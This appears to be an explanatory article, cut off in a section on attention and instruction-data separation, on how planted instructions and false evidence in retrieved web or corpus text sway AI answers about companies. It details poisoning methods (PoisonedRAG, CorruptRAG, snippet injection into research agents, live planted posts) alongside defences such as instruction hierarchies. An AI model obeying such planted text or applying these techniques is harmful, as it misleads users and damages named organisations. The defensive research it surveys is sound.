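# Adversarial content in retrieval-augmented generation and the risks to the organisations it names

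## What retrieval-augmented generation is, and whose interests the retrieved text touches

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and adds their text to a language model's input before the model answers a question. AI search engines work this way, and so do many assistants that companies run over their own files. The model can use facts that were not in its training data, and the user can check where an answer came from. However, anyone who can write or edit those documents also has some influence over the answer, which is often about a company that has no part in the conversation.

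Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a document for someone else's assistant to retrieve. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for writing or placing content so that AI answers cite or mention it. They wrote on behalf of website owners, and found that rewriting a page could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%.

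### From a question to an answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats with the longer text. The text the model predicts from is called its context, and it consists of the instructions of the operator (the company that runs the assistant), the user's question, any retrieved documents and the part of the answer already written.

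A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, which are many millions or billions of numbers. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) write in *PoisonedRAG* that such a model's knowledge stops at a cut-off date, that it sometimes makes things up, and that it has gaps in specialised fields. Lewis and colleagues also note that it cannot easily show where an answer came from. With retrieval, an operator can give the model this morning's price list or a private archive of contracts, and can link to its sources under the answer.

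One of the 2020 experiments shows how much the retrieved documents can affect the answers. Lewis and colleagues chose 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked their system who held each post, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date without retraining the model. The system got 70% and 68% right when the copy matched the year in question, but only 12% and 4% when it did not. They counted it as an advantage that this kind of memory is "human-writable". That is true for a curated encyclopaedia, but when a system retrieves text from the open web, competitors and fraudsters can write some of that text.

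In an invented example, the purchasing manager of a bakery chain asks an AI assistant which company should supply the chain's compostable trays. Brackenholt is an established maker and Velmora is a newer rival.

1. The assistant turns the question into one or more search queries, say one for tray suppliers and one for customer reviews. A search engine returns a list of pages, each with a title, an address and a short extract known as a snippet.
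2. Software keeps the few passages that score as most relevant. The number is small: Lewis and colleagues fetched five or ten passages of 100 words out of 21 million, and the test engine of Aggarwal and colleagues used Google's top five results. For the bakery it keeps Brackenholt's product page, a trade magazine's comparison and a forum thread in which café owners discuss trays.
3. The software assembles the context, pasting the passages in beside the question, usually with labels that mark which part is which. The prompt printed in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) hands the model the question and ten passages, and tells it not to mention the retrieval process.
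4. The model writes its answer token by token: Brackenholt is the safe choice, with certified trays and quick delivery.
5. The assistant shows links to some of the pages.

Lewis and colleagues put the fourth step into a formula. For a question *x* and an answer *y* made of tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on,

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

where *z* runs over the retrieved passages. The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives a passage. The second is the probability of each token given the question, that passage and the answer so far. Since *z* stands inside every term of the product, a passage can bear on every word of the answer, including sentences that carry no link to it. Most later systems put all the passages into one context and skip the weighted sum, but there too each token depends on the whole of what the software pasted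 in.

The links do not reliably show what an answer was based on. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, points out that a system can fetch pages it never cites, write from its parameters alone, or attach citations after it has reached an answer. The purchasing manager sees a recommendation and a few links, but not the passages behind them.

### Company files, the open web and search agents

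A system's exposure depends first on who can write to its sources. A closed company corpus is the most sheltered setting, because the operator knows which documents are in the index, few people can add to it, and a question usually triggers a single retrieval step. Planted text is text that someone puts into a document to change what an AI system says or does. In a closed corpus, it would have to come from an insider, as Zou and colleagues suggest, or arrive in something the company files, such as a supplier's brochure.

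Web search removes that barrier because anyone can publish a page, but the page still has to be among the few results that the model receives.

A search agent issues its own searches, often several, before it answers or acts. In the test environment used in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has up to ten rounds in which it can search, open a page or answer, and what it finds in one round shapes what it looks for in the next. The number of pages varies with the agent's design. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran the same 176 questions through three open systems and counted averages of 28.4, 12.5 and 5.9 different pages per question. An attacker cannot know in advance exactly which searches an agent will make, but each additional search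 is another chance for the agent to pick up a bad page.

### Who has a stake in the answer

The user wants good trays. The operator wants answers that people find useful, and it decides what the assistant retrieves and how. The publisher, here the company that runs the café owners' forum, wants visitors and a forum worth reading. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) warns that AI search moves money and attention from such sources to the platform that summarises them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call the attacker an "external-content adversary", someone who controls web pages, PDFs, emails or other material that an assistant may later fetch. This attacker doesn't need an account with the assistant or access to the model.

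The last role is the named organisation, which is the company, institution or other body that a retrieved document or the answer mentions. A company can hold more than one of these roles. For example, Brackenholt publishes its own product page, and if Velmora pays someone to plant praise of its trays, Velmora is both attacker and named organisation.

Suppose the planted text works and the bakery orders from Velmora. The user can at least open the links, ask a second question or go elsewhere. The operator has logs and can change the system, and the forum can delete the comment. Brackenholt isn't told that anyone asked, and an order it never receives gives it nothing to investigate. It could ask the assistant the same question, but it would get a new answer, which may differ from the one the bakery saw. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT was asked one question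 ten times, it named three competing companies in nine, eight and six of the answers. It never named a fourth organisation, although that organisation's own page on the subject ranked in Bing's results. Repeating the question enough times would only let Brackenholt estimate how often it appears.

An organisation does not control most of what an assistant is likely to cite about it. In the main part of Żatuchin's audit, which covers 66 brands and 12 languages, 82.4% of about 131,500 citations led to websites that a classifier did not associate with the brand. Żatuchin cautions that the classifier does not establish who legally owns a site, so the figure is rough.

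Security frameworks mostly focus on parties other than the organisations named in an answer. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, writes that a third party mounts an indirect injection and that in many cases the primary user is the one harmed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions and ranks instructions by authority. It rightly omits companies that are merely mentioned in an answer, because otherwise anyone could issue instructions in a company's name by putting them on a web page. But this also means that Brackenholt has no way to take part in the exchange.

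Often the user and the named organisation want the same thing. If a planted page falsely reports that a supplier faces bankruptcy, which is close to an example Zou and colleagues give, both the buyer and the supplier are worse off. But their interests can differ, as in the tray case. If Velmora's trays are just as good, the bakery loses nothing, but Brackenholt still loses an order. An evaluation that counts only harm to users would record no harm.

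### Instructions and false evidence

Velmora's marketer could add either of two kinds of text to the forum thread. One is an instruction telling AI systems to rank Velmora first, perhaps hidden in the page's code where human visitors will not see it. This is called indirect prompt injection. The other is false evidence that contains no command, such as a comment by a supposed café owner who reports that Brackenholt's trays leaked and failed a food-safety test. Retrieval poisoning is adding or altering documents so that either kind of text is retrieved for chosen questions.

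Injected instructions and false evidence exploit different weaknesses. An injected instruction works only if the model treats part of a document as a command. False evidence can mislead the user even when the model summarises its sources as the operator intended. It is also harder to filter. Zou and colleagues note that earlier detectors identified injected instructions very reliably, whereas a false customer review looks like any other review.

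In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid text in the code of an otherwise harmless page and changed only its wording, so that one version contained orders to the agent and the other contained third-person claims. Across 13 models and 44 questions, the orders led to the attacker's recommendation in 0.3% of cases and the claims in 2.4%. Gemini 3 Flash alone accounted for more than half of the cases in which the claims succeeded. The same models recommended the attacker's product much more often, in 24.8% of cases, when the false evidence was visible and three search results from apparently unrelated sources agreed on the product.

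False evidence has already misled chatbots outside the laboratory. Bi and colleagues describe a consumer investigation, televised in March 2026, in which investigators made up a fitness tracker called the "Apollo-9" and posted fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices.

### What counts as success

Researchers measure different points on the way from page to recommendation, and their figures are easy to mix up. Four outcomes need separate names.

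| Outcome | What has happened | In the tray example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The planted text reaches the model | The forum thread, with the marketer's comment, is in the context |
| Citation | The answer cites the page that carries it | The thread appears among the links |
| Mention | The answer names the target | The answer notes that Velmora also makes trays |
| Endorsement | The answer recommends the target | The answer suggests buying from Velmora |

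All four can occur in one answer. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a twelve-word sentence at the end of a Reddit snippet was enough to make a research agent describe a non-existent Mexican restaurant near Austin as "highly recommended" and cite the Reddit page.

Citations and mentions do not always occur together. When Zhang and colleagues altered one frequently fetched page per topic, the agent Co-STORM received the altered text in 60.6% of runs. It cited the page in all of those runs but named the planted target in only about half of them. Mentions without citations are also common. *From Prompt to Recommendation* counted one company 30 times in 40 ChatGPT answers that contained no links. The name may have come from the model's training, but the data are not enough to tell.

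Whether a mention counts as an endorsement depends on the judge. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* counts a recommendation only when the answer presents the brand as an option the user could choose, and excludes neutral or incidental mentions. Bi and colleagues count any positive framing in the final answer, even a phrase as mild as "worth considering".

This vocabulary was developed to describe promotion, and it fits attacks on a company less well. Merely mentioning the made-up food-safety failure in an answer is enough to damage Brackenholt. The answer could also leave Brackenholt out, which none of the four outcomes covers, and a researcher would notice the omission only by comparing the answer with one produced from clean sources.

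The most common summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal was reached. For Zou and colleagues the goal is a chosen answer to a chosen question. With *M* such questions, a document collection *D* and a set of planted texts *G*,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{answer to } Q_i \text{ using } D \cup G \;=\; R_i\,\big]$$

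where *Rᵢ* is the answer the attacker wants for question *Qᵢ* and the bracket counts 1 if the system gives it and 0 if not. Five planted texts per question, in a collection of about 2.7 million, produced a rate of 97% on one standard set of questions. Chen and colleagues use the same name for the share of answers that recommend the attacker's product.

The success rate depends as much on which runs are counted as on the goal. The mention rate for Co-STORM is 30.7% over all runs and 50.6% over the runs in which the altered text reached the agent. Bi and colleagues report only the second kind of figure. Chen and colleagues report 24.8%, but they assume that the search engine returns at least one of the attacker's pages.

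## How planted text comes to be retrieved

Planted text can change an answer only if the software fetches it. In a closed corpus, this depends mainly on a similarity score, while on the web a search engine has to return the page first. Most early research on retrieval poisoning skipped the search engine by putting the planted texts straight into a collection. Two studies from 2026 deal with the web. In one, researchers simulated comments on pages that research agents already fetch. In the other, they published real posts and waited to see whether AI search products would cite them.

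### Chunks, embeddings and similarity scores

Documents are often too long to include whole in a model's context, so the software first cuts them into chunks. OmniThink, one of the research agents discussed below, uses chunks of about 1,000 characters. The software ranks each chunk separately for retrieval, so a comment in a forum thread can reach the model without the reply that calls it an advertisement.

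A program called an encoder turns each chunk into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The question gets an embedding too, and the retriever compares the two. Zou and colleagues write the score of a text *T* for a question *Q* as

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\big)$$

where *f_Q* and *f_T* are the encoders for questions and texts, which may be the same program. Sim is usually the dot product of the two lists or their cosine similarity. For a question embedding **q** and a text embedding **t**,

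$$\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{t} = \sum_i q_i t_i, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert}$$

The retriever keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores, often five.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the bakery's question about compostable trays has the embedding (2, 2, 1), whose length is 3, and the collection holds four chunks.

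| Chunk | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marketer's comment praising Velmora | (3, 3, 1) | 13 | 0.99 |
| Brackenholt's product page | (2, 1, 2) | 8 | 0.89 |
| The trade magazine's comparison | (4, 0, 3) | 11 | 0.73 |
| Brackenholt's company history | (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 0.33 |

With *k* = 2, cosine similarity selects the comment and Brackenholt's product page. The dot product favours long vectors, so it selects the comment and the magazine instead. The comment ranks first under both because the marketer wrote it to resemble what a buyer would ask. Neither formula depends on who wrote a text or whether it is true. Some systems instead use a keyword score such as BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the question, and a marketer can include those words too.

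### What web search adds

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step between the search engine and the model, in which a program called a reranker scores the candidate pages for relevance and credibility. The model writes from the pages that remain. Search engines also use signals that a page's author can't simply type in, such as links from other sites. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov note that ranking well is hard enough to sustain a search-optimisation industry worth more than $80 billion a year.

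The model may receive very little text from each page. A search snippet runs to about 25 words, and the three research agents in the Cornell Tech study normally get nothing more from Reddit, because Reddit blocks the simple requests they use to fetch pages. If a 13-word advertisement gets into a snippet of that size, it makes up about a third of what the model reads from the page. When an agent fetches a whole page, the advertisement makes up a smaller share of the text and may fall outside the part that the software keeps. The agent Co-STORM, for example, cuts the combined text from all pages to 1,000 words per turn.

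### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

Much of the later work uses the framework of PoisonedRAG, an attack Zou and colleagues published in 2025. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then writes texts that meet two conditions. The retrieval condition requires the text to be among the *k* texts that the retriever selects. The generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when it has that text as context.

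A planted text must resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved, and it must also give the model the false answer. These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question gets a high similarity score but gives the model no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that states the false claim.

The experiments tested the two parts of the planted text, the repeated question and the false claim, separately and together. They used 100 factual questions per collection, with five texts planted for each question and five retrieved. On the Natural Questions collection, the repeated question alone filled all five places but produced the target answer only 3% of the time. The false claim alone filled about half the places and produced the target answer 69% of the time. Texts with both parts filled 96% of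 the places and produced it 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, another standard collection, the false claims were close enough to the questions to fill nearly every place without the repeated question.

The abstract reports a 90% success rate against collections of millions of texts. This showed that a large clean collection offers little protection when a handful of planted texts match the question better. But there were five planted texts for five retrieval places, so the result covers an extreme case in which nearly every source the model receives repeats the same falsehood.

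### One document instead of five

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, limited the attacker to one planted text per question. They had found that, for most of 50 ordinary questions, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant, so five planted texts would outnumber the genuine ones. Their attack, CorruptRAG, leaves the other four retrieved passages unchanged and presents the correct answer as out of date, a claim that models' answers tend to reflect. It succeeded in 84% to 98% of cases across three collections and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever and limited to one text, succeeded in 52% to 83%.

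Both attacks got their single text retrieved almost every time, so CorruptRAG's advantage came from the generation condition. CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer in advance, which is easy for a factual question but less clear for "who should supply our trays?". *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends single-document attacks to questions that require several linked facts, and reports higher success rates than earlier methods on six models.

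These rates depend heavily on what else the collection contains. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard collections, then enlarged each collection twice with texts that supported the correct answers. On Natural Questions, the rate for PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%. They attribute the starting rate, which is lower than in the original experiments, to their use of a different language model, since the original one is no longer available. The rate for the stronger version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

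Retrieval explains much of the drop. PoisonedRAG's retrieval score, which combines the share of retrieved texts that are planted with the share of planted texts that are retrieved, fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues had the system retrieve more texts from the enlarged collections, it retrieved more planted ones, but most attacks did no better because it also retrieved more correct texts. The exception was CorruptRAG, which did better on the medium-sized collection.

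This suggests that a company with many accurate, relevant documents about it is harder to misrepresent than one with few. But the researchers added the correct texts themselves, and a small supplier can't count on anyone doing that for it.

In the benchmark, the dot product was also easier to exploit than cosine similarity, probably because an attacker can raise the score by making the vector longer. Attacks worked less well in multi-turn conversations, where the software rewrites the question before searching, and against a system that skips retrieval when the model does not need it. The most effective of the seven defences combined filtering with changes to how the system answers.

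All of these experiments assume that the attacker can write to the collection. Zou and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to fake news sites and to Wikipedia, where an earlier study conservatively estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of documents. But even when an attacker can easily plant text, a system may not retrieve it.

*The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that when assistants list their sources to earn users' trust, they also show attackers which sites to write on. In a pilot test, the researchers published a profile of a fictional person on LinkedIn and Wikipedia, and both ChatGPT and Perplexity used it in their answers. The test confirms that this route exists but doesn't show how often it works, because there were no genuine pages about the invented person to compete with the profile.

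In their offline tests, Choi and colleagues also imitated the phrasing of documents that a system had already retrieved. On Natural Questions with one common retriever, their attack reduced GPT-4o's accuracy more than PoisonedRAG did, even though fewer of its texts reached the context. Their texts filled an average of 3.7 of the five places in the context, compared with 4.8 for PoisonedRAG. GPT-4o's accuracy was 50% without an attack, 34% under PoisonedRAG and 17% under their attack.

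### Pages that research agents fetch repeatedly

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that different searches on one topic often return the same pages, and that the public can add text to many of them. This makes it less important that an attacker can't predict a research agent's searches.

The 176 questions put to the open agents STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink fell into 11 clusters of closely related wordings, on topics such as cancelling a Comcast contract, brunch in Detroit and antivirus software. User-generated content (UGC), meaning pages the public can write to, made up 16.7% of the URLs that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. More than half of each agent's UGC URLs were from Reddit.

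To find pages that come up repeatedly, they defined the recurrence of a page *u* for an agent *A* over a cluster of questions *Q*:

$$\rho_A(u;Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[u \in R_A(q)\big]$$

Here *R_A(q)* is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question *q*, and the bracket equals 1 if the page is in that set and 0 otherwise. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba with a Dyson, which gives that page a recurrence of 1. For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 clusters contained a UGC page that appeared for two or more questions. The exception was weight-loss supplements, where STORM retrieved one such page and the other agents retrieved none. The researchers suggest that health authorities' websites dominate those results.

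The attack was a simulation that altered nothing on the live web. For each agent and cluster, the researchers chose the UGC page that the agent had retrieved most often. Their software intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and, only if that page appeared, added about 13 words to its snippet promoting an invented business or product.

Because the promoted names were invented, no report mentioned one unless the altered snippet had reached the agent. With *E* for exposure and *M* for mention, that gives

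$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[M \mid E]$$

For Co-STORM this is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 0.307.

| Agent | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attacker's content was "cited in 38-51% of the generated reports". The last column shows that this range is actually the mention rate once the search engine has returned the altered snippet, as the introduction states. Across all reports, the agents mentioned the invented name in 22% to 37% and cited the altered page in 34% to 61%.

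In one example, a user asks Co-STORM for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin. In the unaltered run, it recommends Matt's El Rancho, Suerte and El Naranjo, the last with a link to a Reddit thread about food in the city. In the altered run, the search engine returns a Reddit thread whose snippet ends with an added sentence praising "Sol Azteca", a restaurant that does not exist. Co-STORM adds every returned snippet to its working notes without filtering, and its report recommends Sol Azteca. Across the Austin cluster, Co-STORM named the restaurant in 62.5% of the runs in which it received the altered snippet.

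Suerte and El Naranjo are missing from the published extract of the altered report, although Matt's El Rancho is still there. The planted sentence may not be the reason, since two runs of the same agent can differ. But a real restaurant would suffer this kind of loss without hearing of it.

Altering three pages instead of one raised exposure to between 66% and 88%, and mentions to between 33% and 46%. STORM named the invented roadside-assistance company every time it received the altered snippet but never named the invented cryptocurrency, though each topic accounts for only a small number of runs. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that the model is more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. They attribute OmniThink's lower rates to its design, which passes on only the three chunks most similar to each section of the report.

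In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved. When agents received it, they still mentioned the invented name in 30% to 53% of cases, which was 18% to 31% of all reports. None of the three agents filters out individual passages within a page before processing the page.

The most informative follow-up used 460 questions about medical supplements, after forum moderators had reported attempts of this kind. The questions were more varied than those in the original clusters, and Co-STORM's exposure fell from 60.6% to 21.5%. When exposed, it still mentioned the invented compound 46.5% of the time, close to its earlier rate. Its overall mention rate fell to 10%, nearly all because it retrieved the planted text less often.

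The higher exposure figures warrant caution. The researchers picked each target page from the agents' logs for the same questions they then used to measure the attack, and they chose topics where UGC was likely to appear. In the snippet test, they also assumed that the search engine would show the planted sentence, but a real snippet might quote a different comment. They did not test how long a planted comment would survive moderation. The rates after exposure come from agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and may not hold for current models.

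The commercial systems are harder to judge because outsiders can see only the sources these systems cite. On the same 176 questions, user-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of OpenAI Deep Research's. The researchers did not attack either system, because that would have required posting false content publicly.

### A test with real posts

Liu and colleagues published harmless invented material on the live web and later deleted it. They first put 120 questions to ten AI search products, six Chinese and four English-language, and recorded 17,211 citations. The citations were concentrated on a few websites, with the 20 most cited sites receiving 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, Baidu's assistant. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited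 sites. On 15 of these platforms, they met low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 27 articles across nine platforms. The articles covered three topics: a made-up engineering concept, a made-up keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers. Each article contained markers, which were distinctive names or figures that the researchers could recognise if they appeared in an answer.

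Within seven days, eight of the ten products had cited an article about the made-up concept. Only three had cited an article about programmers, a subject with plenty of existing coverage, and three had cited one about the keyboard. Across all 1,004 responses that week, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% contained a marker. Liu and colleagues report much higher rates for the concept, 62.9% and 32.2%, but these count only responses from the day a product first cited an article onward, and so exclude products that never did. On the same basis, 36.4% of the keyboard responses cited an article but only 4.7% contained a marker.

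The researchers then repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a toy, a bookstore and a soymilk stall, each with three posts. This time 32.4% of 2,100 responses cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. Posts were cited in 58.1% of the responses about an imaginary photography project, but in none of the 210 about an aroma storage box. The researchers' inspection suggests that the search products misread the box's name and searched for the wrong thing. DeepSeek cited none of the posts in either experiment.

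Most of these subjects were new to the web, so there were few other pages to retrieve for a question about them. That makes the retrieval condition much easier to meet than it would be when trying to displace an established company. The debate about programmers is closer to the established-company case, and the posts had little effect there. Liu and colleagues do not claim reliable manipulation of arbitrary answers or recommendations. A rumour about a little-known supplier might face no more competition than the posts about the soymilk stall did, although they didn't test negative claims about real companies.

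Publishing more articles produced more citations, but with diminishing returns. One article on an invented subject produced 24 citations across the ten products, while 20 articles on another produced 128. The difference can't be attributed to volume alone, because each quantity was tested with a different subject and published at a different time. Deleting articles did not stop the citations immediately. The researchers removed the original 27 articles after eleven days, but ByteDance's assistant Doubao still cited the made-up concept on each of the next four days.

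They also paid a commercial optimisation service $14 to promote an invented research topic. The service published 13 posts in under half an hour, and within another hour Doubao had cited one and repeated its markers. This single purchase doesn't show how often such services succeed.

### Websites that the attacker owns

An older way to gain visibility is black-hat search engine optimisation (SEO), which means building a website and raising its search ranking by deceptive means, such as networks of fake links. Chen, Hong and colleagues studied it in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-enhanced Search Engines against Black-hat SEO Manipulation* (ACM Web Conference 2026). According to Liu and colleagues, the paper examines how black-hat SEO, and a version adapted to language models, can favour attacker-controlled sites in search. The word "resilience" in the title suggests that AI search does not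 pick up everything people put online.

In one part of the live test, Liu and colleagues wrote matched articles about five obscure travel destinations. They placed one of each pair on a platform that AI search often cites and the other on one that it rarely or never cites. For all five destinations, the frequently cited platform was the first to produce a citation or marker. The best result on the rarely or never cited platforms took 20 posts. Forty posts on a WordPress site that the researchers hosted themselves produced no citation within a week, though that is a short time for a new site.

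AI search's resistance to unknown websites does little to protect Brackenholt if the text is planted on a site it already favours. Velmora's marketer would probably gain very little from setting up a new tray-review site, but a comment in the café owners' thread doesn't need its own reputation, because the search engine ranks the thread.

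## Why the model cannot reliably tell retrieved text from instructions

Developers train models to use the labels in the context to follow instructions from the operator and the user but not those in a retrieved forum thread. This training often works, but nothing in a standard language model enforces this distinction, so a command hidden in a forum comment can still affect the answer. A false claim in the same comment is a different problem, because the operator wants the model to use what the thread contains.

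### Role labels in a single sequence

A language model reads its context as one sequence of tokens. The software divides the sequence into messages, using special tokens reserved for marking where each message starts and ends, and labels each message with a role. OpenAI's guide to the format of its gpt-oss models lists five roles, from highest to lowest priority when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant and tool.

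| Role label | Contents in the bakery example | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| System | Settings such as the date and the available tools | The model's maker |
| Developer | Instructions for helping businesses choose suppliers | The operator |
| User | The question about compostable trays | The purchasing manager |
| Assistant | The search queries | The model |
| Tool | Brackenholt's product page, the magazine's comparison and the forum thread | Brackenholt, the magazine, café owners and Velmora's marketer |

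In the May 2024 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) specifies that the application always sets the role and the model never generates it. Velmora's marketer therefore can't give a comment more authority by typing "developer" above it, as long as the software stops outside text from producing real special tokens. The same document describes the user role as both the place for the user's own words and a catch-all for data, so a retrieved page could carry the same label as the question.

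Even a correct tool label gives the model little information about who wrote the retrieved text. It marks both Brackenholt's own product page and the marketer's comment as search results, with the same level of authority.

### Training models to rank their instructions

Models follow the ranking only because developers train them to. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models often gave text from strangers the same priority as the operator's instructions. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the operator first, the user second and third-party content last.

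The model was supposed to follow lower-ranked instructions when they were compatible with higher-ranked ones. If an operator sets up a car-sales assistant and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should follow both instructions. If the user tells it to sell a car for $1, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

For compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into smaller instructions and placed these at different ranks. They then trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, a method they call context ignorance.

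They applied a stricter rule to web pages, treating every instruction in a search result as conflicting. A second model, which they rewarded for confusing the first, inserted instructions into search results. They then trained the first model to give the answer it would have given without the inserted instructions.

The new model resisted attacks better than a similar model without this training on every main test, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training data, including instructions returned by tools other than the browser. Simply describing the ranking in the system message worked much less well. However, the trained model more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

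*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the instruction hierarchy from three levels to five. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary training data also reinforce the ranking, because the model almost always obeys the system prompt in recorded conversations. The better a model learns this pattern, the more undue influence it will give to text mislabelled as higher-ranking.

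Context ignorance has no obvious equivalent for false evidence. If a comment contains a command, the right training target is the answer the model would give without the command. But developers can't choose the right target for a comment reporting that Brackenholt's trays leaked unless they know whether the report is true.

### How databases separate commands from data

Older software faced a similar problem and largely solved it. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type SQL and the database may run it. This attack is called SQL injection.

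The remedy is a parameterised query. The developer writes the command in advance with an empty slot, and the database receives the visitor's text separately as the value for that slot, so it can't interpret the text as part of the command. Processors have a comparable safeguard, which marks areas of memory as data so that their contents will not run as a program.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, he explains that SQL handles commands and data through different processes. In a language model, "there is only ever 'next token'", and developers try to add the distinction between instruction and data through training and labels. He gives the example of a job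 applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges on their behalf. If developers can't rule this out, they can still limit what the program can do, for example by denying it access to sensitive tools while it reads email from strangers. This is good advice for an assistant that sends messages or makes payments, but it helps Brackenholt less, because an assistant whose only tool is a search engine can still recommend Velmora.

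### Shared embeddings and attention

The model differs from a database from the first step of its computation, which converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers like the ones that retrievers use for whole chunks. A standard model uses one table of embeddings for the entire context, so the word "recommend" starts with the same numbers in the operator's instructions and in the marketer's comment. Information about the word's role has to come from its position or from surrounding tokens, including the special tokens that mark the message.

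The model then passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers at one position by adding up contributions from other positions. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split that sum by the origin of the text:

$$\tilde h_c = \underbrace{\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_{cj}W_V h_j}_{\text{trusted text}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\in U}\alpha_{cj}W_V h_j}_{\text{untrusted text}}$$

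Here *c* is the position that the model is updating, *T* and *U* are the positions of trusted and untrusted text, and *hⱼ* is the list of numbers at position *j* from the previous layer. *W_V* is a grid of numbers learned in training, and the weight *α_cj* determines how much position *j* contributes.

Suppose the model is about to name a supplier and gives 30% of its attention to the instructions and the question, and 70% to the retrieved passages. If the trusted text contributes an average value of 1 to one of the numbers the model computes, and the retrieved text contributes 3, the result is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4. The next step receives 2.4, with no record of how much came from each source. A real model has thousands of such numbers at each position and can use some of them to track roles, but it has to learn to do so, whereas a database keeps the slot separate by design.

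Setting the weights for untrusted text to zero would stop the mixing. It would also stop the model from using anything it retrieved.

### The limit on recovering a text's origin

Pant and colleagues use a standard result from statistics to show when a perfect classifier of origins is impossible. Let *Z* be the model's internal numbers at some position. Trusted text produces the possible values of *Z* with probabilities *P*, and untrusted text produces them with probabilities *Q*. The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are:

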